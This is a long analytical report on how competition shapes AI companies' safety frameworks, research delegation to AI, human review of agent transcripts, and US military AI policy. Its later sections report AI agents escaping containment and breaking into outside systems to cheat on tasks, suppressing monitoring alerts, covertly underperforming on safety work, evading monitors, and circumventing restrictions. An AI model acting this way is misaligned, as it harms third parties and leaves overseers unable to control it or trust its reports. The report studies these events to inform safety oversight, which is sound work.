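| | Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it collapses | Deal is worthwhile if its chance of holding is above |
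|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pessimist** | 75% | 10% | 95% | 24% |
| **Optimist** | 10% | 5% | 50% | 89% |

The pessimist should accept even a fragile deal, while the optimist needs one that is almost certain to last. They could therefore disagree about signing even if they agree on how reliable the inspections are.

*Plan A* proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove the hardware needed for a renewed race. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls this a version of MAIM, the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. One advantage over MAIM is that both countries would enter the arrangement deliberately, so they could agree in advance on what would trigger an attack. But, as with MAIM, a leader might not be willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival in time.

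The political assumptions may be the weakest part of the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. A commenter on its launch post objected that the plan requires political leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy must therefore involve China. The commenter thought the United States was more likely to take over its AI companies, and could not find that option in the scenario. Something close to it happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and leaves a small committee in control.

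Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he favors a plan in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. The United States could start without waiting for a treaty, but until China responded, American officials would face the same argument that OpenBrain's committee heard in October 2027.

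## What competition has done to companies' safety practice

In *AI 2027*, a fictional committee keeps a suspect model in use because a rival is two months behind. Real developers have written down in advance how a rival's behavior could change their own precautions, in policies called frontier safety frameworks that describe how they will detect and reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The frameworks describe what companies are prepared to do, so evidence of what they have done has to come from their tests, reports and releases.

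### What happens to a safeguard if a rival does without it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have answered this question in writing. The table quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the earlier policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025.

| Framework | Operative words | Company's stated reason |
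|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | The rival has already raised the risk, which limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic would add little to the total risk |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | Some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them |
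| Anthropic, July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | If careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |

OpenAI attaches three conditions. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

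The promise to stay more protective is weaker than it sounds, because the least careful developer determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 2, OpenAI could lower its own to anything above 2. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a change satisfies it.

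All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others have already created. The idea is reasonable for misuse. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will look for the least protected model, so a second unprotected model of the same ability helps them little. The idea works much less well for misalignment, because a rival's misaligned model does not make a company's own model any safer.

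Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers how well rivals protect similar models when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse. The framework doesn't list this consideration for releasing models that could automate AI research or act on misaligned aims, though the company compares its security with rivals' in every case. OpenAI's clause applies to all the dangers the company tracks, including AI self-improvement.

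Meta included a similar comparison in its original framework of February 2025. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and a model cannot do that if a rival's model already makes the attack possible. Meta updated the framework in April 2026.

The clauses show that companies expect competition to pressure them to lower their safeguards, but not that any company has yet done so for this reason. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

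### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if a new model became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons of mass destruction.

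Anthropic replaced this policy on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in use. The change affects future protections. For example, Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, and now recommends it to the industry instead.

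Anthropic had been widening its exception for careless rivals for years. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

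The new policy still contains two promises to delay development, both for models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

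The leading companies are weeks apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. It will also find it hard to get strong evidence about every competitor's precautions, since much of that work is private.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its default. It used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead. This change matters most when companies know little about one another. If all companies followed the same rule and had no evidence about the others, they would keep strong safeguards under the old rule and weaker ones under the new rule. In a stag hunt, such a change of default could be enough to move everyone to the worse equilibrium.

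Anthropic said it made the revision because its tests could not clearly establish whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. In other statements, it put more weight on competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the best-documented case of rivalry weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself cited competition.

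The old policy also had a flaw that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, think admitting such constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not honor. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new risk reports that came with them.

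Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy also requires approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. These provisions allow the company to act cautiously but do not require it to.

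### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI appears to have cut its testing time sharply. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but sometimes only days for newer models. OpenAI released its new risk framework shortly after such reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

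OpenAI's own explanation, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Experts also carry out slower investigations, either to check that the automated tests measure the right things or to provide more evidence when an internal safety group asks for it.

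A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a shorter testing period need not mean less testing. But some of the most informative tests are slow. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to help find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology is. It says the results remain ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A fast race can therefore make a slow test useless even if nobody cuts it. The same could happen to a long search for hidden aims in a model.

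Companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports. In 2025 OpenAI published the safety report for deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, about three weeks after launch. Google also took about three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first release it described as experimental, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. When a safety report comes out after launch, outsiders cannot examine the evidence and object before the public starts using the model. The testing itself may still have been done before launch, because a company can test first and write later.

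xAI (2025) says in its framework that people's interactions with Grok on the social network X help the company identify and reduce risks faster. Public use is a sensible way to discover that a chatbot gives offensive answers, but a poor way to discover a danger that could do irreversible harm the first time it appears.

Meta did better with Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI program. When the model launched on April 8, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the model's safety report. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals at the time, so a company that is behind does not always delay its safety report.

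### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025, the experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and solid tests of whether its models scheme, and OpenAI with strong external testing. The institute urges Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, replace vague danger thresholds with numerical ones, and put as much effort into preventing misalignment as into detecting it.

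The institute is not neutral, since it published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Its grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that does careful safety work but doesn't disclose it would score badly.

The 2025 grades still show that safety practice differed a great deal among five companies in the same race, so rivalry cannot be the only thing that determines it. The companies with the lowest grades were also generally behind in capability. That may be because companies that are behind take more risks, but it could equally be because their leaders care less about catastrophic risk, and five companies are too few to tell.

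### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could raise safety standards instead of lowering them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the aim was to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

The idea has worked best for written policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track draw partly on Meta's. Some companies have also copied a working safeguard, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block requests related to biological weapons.

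Governments deserve part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind was the third company to adopt one, in May 2024. That month, at an international summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. Most of the twelve frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses came after the summit. More recently, xAI (2026) drew on the European Union's code of practice for its latest framework, and OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. Voluntary frameworks helped inspire these laws, as Anthropic had hoped, and the laws now apply to companies that might not have followed its example.

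Exceptions to safety rules may have spread from one company to another, as safeguards did. Anthropic broadened its clause about careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. OpenAI does not say where it got the idea, and two companies under the same pressure could have thought of it separately.

The race to the top has done least to promote expensive safeguards. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 protections in place at a reasonable cost, but it also cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a "collective-action problem", because one company's protections are worth much less if others lack them. In its latest promise to match rivals, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match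 a competitor's much better safeguard, but only if this would cost no more than it cost the competitor. It does not promise to delay a model to do so.

Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly hasn't happened. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are too limited to show that the risk is high, which makes them a weak basis for asking rivals to slow down.

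Customers could reward safety too. Anthropic's success at least shows that a reputation for caution is compatible with growth. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* calls it the most valuable AI startup in the world, and the accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees. But customers may be paying for reliability, which they can see for themselves, rather than for Anthropic's search for hidden aims in its models.

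Amodei no longer thinks competing on safety is enough. In September 2026 he wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that companies must also slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

### Companies that held back

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022. Releasing it then would have pushed the frontier forward, and Anthropic initially used it for safety research instead. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI had pushed the frontier forward by launching ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

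OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Earlier that summer, a group of its AI agents had escaped from a contained environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under its framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

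OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and moved risky work into more isolated computer systems. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could run about a fifth more work on the same chips.

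This is good evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes spend resources on safety measures that its rivals may not match. But OpenAI acted after an accident. Until then, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's response was also milder than its framework seems to require. The company had said it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it continued some work on Astra under stricter security. Whether this broke its promise depends on whether the rule covers a model that "may" be at that level. Anthropic found the same ambiguity in its own thresholds.

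Google DeepMind made its framework stricter in April 2026, also without waiting for a common rule. It added lower danger thresholds to catch significant risks before they become severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement but criticizes its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgment. In September, without waiting for rivals, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same ongoing access as its employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

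### How much of this is due to rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competition as a reason for changing their written safety commitments, so its effect is clearest there. The evidence that competition has also shortened safety tests is weaker, because OpenAI attributes the shorter tests to its faster pace of releases. Competition probably contributes to that pace, but so do better training methods, and a company without rivals would also want to release improvements quickly.

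Some cuts in testing have little to do with rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework, which made tests for political disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune. Its reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which require thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Critics may think these criteria are too narrow, but that looks like a disagreement about which risks matter.

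Less frequent testing can be an improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Either haste or inexperience with a new kind of test could explain such lapses.

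Investor pressure is harder to separate from competition, since investors judge a company partly against its rivals. Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. In September 2026, AI stocks fell after leaders of all four top American developers called for a slowdown. If investors cared only about which company was ahead, a slowdown by all four should have mattered little. The fall suggests that investors also want the whole industry to move fast. If so, shareholders would still press companies to move fast even if a common rule removed the pressure from rivals. Share prices move for many reasons, however, so one week's fall is weak evidence.

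Overconfidence and honest disagreement can lead companies to behave as they would in a race. When tests for biological risk are inconclusive, careful people will disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a company with a release date will find it easy to accept the more reassuring interpretation. Amodei says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. If that was his real reason, Anthropic would have kept developing models at the time even without competitors.

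Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment is that if responsible developers stopped while others continued, those that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research and the world could become less safe. The argument, an example of Tan's "saviour premium", depends on Anthropic being right that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

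## How much AI companies already delegate to their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their AI research their own models do. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its measurements in September, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and described its methods so that rivals could measure the same things. These figures are the most direct evidence of how much developers delegate to AI, but they do not include the developers' reasons.

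Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making. The table shows what the two companies have disclosed about each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution** | Claude writes over 90% of merged code; about 30,000 agents work at once | Agents work 5.7 days for every human workday |
| **Review** | People read about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | 0.001–0.01% of coding transcripts go to a person |
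| **Choosing research directions** | AI leads 26% of research work, but people set the larger goals | People set priorities |
| **Approving major training runs and releases** | People | People |

Most of the figures date from between August and November 2026. OpenAI's review figure is from March.

### Execution

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic accepted into its codebase. Its share passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by November. That share can hardly rise further, and it is based on lines of code, which are a poor guide to progress. Anthropic calculates that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as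 much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a better picture, because it grades research work by how much the AI does alone. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, more than 90% of the work was at or above "AI collaborates", the level at which AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

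In September, OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organization. In November, it put the figure at 5.7. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday.

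According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

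So far, delegation mostly speeds up researchers rather than replacing them. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting its staff. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Review

Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for harmful behavior in transcripts, the records of what its agents did. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

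That number understates how much humans check, because it covers only dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and engineers also see some of what their own agents do. Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends on how well the filters pick out the serious cases. Suppose 20 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts show real sabotage. If the filters picked 50 at random, reviewers would find one case of sabotage about every two years. If the filters put 90% of the serious cases among those 50, reviewers would find 18 a week. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

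Reviewers also need time to act on what they find. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week after it is created. If an accident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a human reader, reviewers who read 50 a week would need almost two years, although the company could assign more people in an emergency.

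AI companies can no longer have people read everything their agents write. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through the text those agents generated. Any company that uses agents on this scale has to rely on automated review, even if it has no rivals.

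### Decisions

Under the definition of "AI leads" behind the 26% figure, people still approve the results. The figure therefore does not support the summary by Pistillo and colleagues, who take it to mean that companies increasingly leave high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, to AI agents. Later in the same report, they write that senior staff and safety and security committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions. OpenAI likewise says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

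AI models are quickly gaining a larger role in choosing which experiments to run. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

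Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The increase shows that the models are improving at a kind of decision that people still mostly make. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had done badly.

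The people who approve a model release depend on evidence that AI helped to prepare. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents create some of the data and environments for safety tests, then filter and analyze the findings. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. A committee can therefore still make the final decision but lose much of its ability to check the facts behind it.

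Experts also disagree about whether the models have reached the point where stricter rules should apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra goes further in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). She reads Anthropic's policy and METR's later findings as showing that AI has already "dramatically" accelerated the company's research, as the policy defines this. Anthropic told investors in November only that it might soon meet that definition.

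### Whether the systems are aligned

Anthropic's Risk Report argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior across the board. The company's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately bad training and its analysis of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they can fail separately. If each of the four independently halves the risk, together they cut it by a factor of 16. If all four assume that a misaligned model would reveal itself in tests, they may cut it by little more than half. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at hiding their abilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

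Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Earlier in the year, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge.

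Agents have since acted outside their limits on real computer systems. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite include these:

- OpenAI's agents interfered with American government websites, entered an Australian government site, and used a German wiki as a message board.
- Google's Gemini broke into three companies.
- Meta's AI broke into another company.
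- Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during Anthropic's security tests.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it searched for such cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which had happened in January and came to light only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

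Four cases in 481 million is a very low rate, but Anthropic's agents now generate 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At that volume, something that happens once in a hundred million transcripts would happen every week or two. The comparison is only rough, because most of those transcripts come from ordinary work, where the models have stronger safeguards and fewer opportunities to do harm.

The incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of a hidden plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a security failure, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A model with these faults could do great damage without seeking power, but it would be less likely than a scheming model to work patiently to pass its aims on to its successors.

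Hacking tests are also a special case, because testers turn some safeguards off and ask the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes the same problem in everyday work. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, it had got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

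OpenAI's misalignment reports are more relevant to AI research itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite one about agents that suppressed alerts from the system monitoring them, and another about covert underperformance on safety research tasks, which is hard to distinguish from honest failure.

Monitoring may also be getting less reliable. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape weak containment in simulated tests, newer models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute found that no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

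These results measure how well models can escape monitoring when researchers tell them to, not whether they try to in ordinary use. But Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags come from AI systems that read transcripts. If the transcripts reveal less, the filters and the 50 human readings will catch less. A company could then report the same monitoring figures every month while its oversight got worse.

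### Usefulness or rivalry

Pistillo and colleagues attribute the growth of delegation to strategic advantage and competitive pressure, though much of it would probably have happened anyway because it saves so much labor. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

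Businesses outside the AI race delegate too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, often handing over a whole task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 coding sessions and finds that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work in much the same way. However, ordinary businesses also have competitors, so universities or public laboratories would be a better comparison.

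The timing also suggests that usefulness drives delegation. The leading companies were already racing in February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work. Over the following months, the biggest change was in what the models could do. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Rivalry may still have made Anthropic adopt each improvement sooner, and it probably helped produce the improvements.

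To find how rivalry affects delegation, researchers would have to look for tasks that a company would leave to people if it had no rivals, such as a safety review that staff consider valuable but slow. The total amount of delegation is less revealing because it includes tasks that any company would hand over. Suppose delegating a task brings a company 10 units of benefit and causes mistakes that do 4 units of harm. Any company would delegate it. If the benefit were only 3, a company without rivals would leave the task to people, but a company that also gained 2 by staying ahead would delegate it.

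Several kinds of evidence could help:

- Internal records could show managers removing a human check because a rival was close.
- Companies with small leads might delegate more than equally capable companies with large ones.
- Companies might hand over work that their models still do worse than people.
- Companies might restore human checks if a common rule slowed all of them down.

Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. This is a modest sign that rivalry matters, though doing less research could also cause the shift. The company plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which suggests it can delay some delegation even if its rivals don't.

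Rivalry more clearly limits what the public can learn about how far competition has gone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and took no payment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped midway through the investigation.

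### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give AI the power to make decisions for them. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand this power to superintelligent AI and believe it should in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

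Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening". Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

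Amodei's distinction works well for driving but less well for AI research. An agent that trains a new model is completing a task, but its choices along the way can affect how every later model behaves. The two companies' practices are also more similar than the argument suggests. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, and Claude already leads a quarter of the research at Anthropic, with its staff supervising. Both companies say people should stay in charge.

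## How governments and militaries treat speed and human control

American officials describe AI as a race, but mostly one for customers, technical standards and military use. China's published plans barely mention artificial general intelligence. The models of state rivalry instead treat a government as a single player that wants to build the most capable AI first. The American and Chinese governments have both pledged to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, while their armed forces try to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

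### What the United States has said and done

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The country in second place would still get some of these benefits, which weakens the incentive to cut corners. In the RAND model, when being first was worth 10 and being second was worth 2, accelerating raised a country's payoff by 2. If being second were worth 8, accelerating would raise it by only 0.5.

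The AI Action Plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", as the law firm Steptoe points out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. But it does recommend research on interpreting and controlling AI, and it acknowledges that frontier systems are poorly understood, which makes them hard to use in defense. It also calls for the Defense Department to look for work it can automate and to make the automation permanent as quickly as practicable wherever it succeeds.

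The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, went further in a January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memo that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define "alignment", but in a document about AI he probably meant it in the technical sense, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets it that way. If so, the memo is unusually direct evidence that rivalry lowers safety standards, because the official in charge gives the race as his reason. He could also have meant agreement among the department's offices, since much of the memo is about removing bureaucratic obstacles. The Navy has since adopted the same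 trade-off in its own strategy.

The memo also contains specific orders:

- The department must be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. This will be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".
- A project called Agent Network will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
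- Officials will report every month on how fast the department's leading AI projects are deploying their systems.

The 30-day limit leaves little time for slow tests. Developers will have tested the models before release, but not necessarily for military purposes. According to The Decoder, the department's generative AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. They use it for everything from office work to combat operations, so the total doesn't measure how many military decisions AI now makes or shapes.

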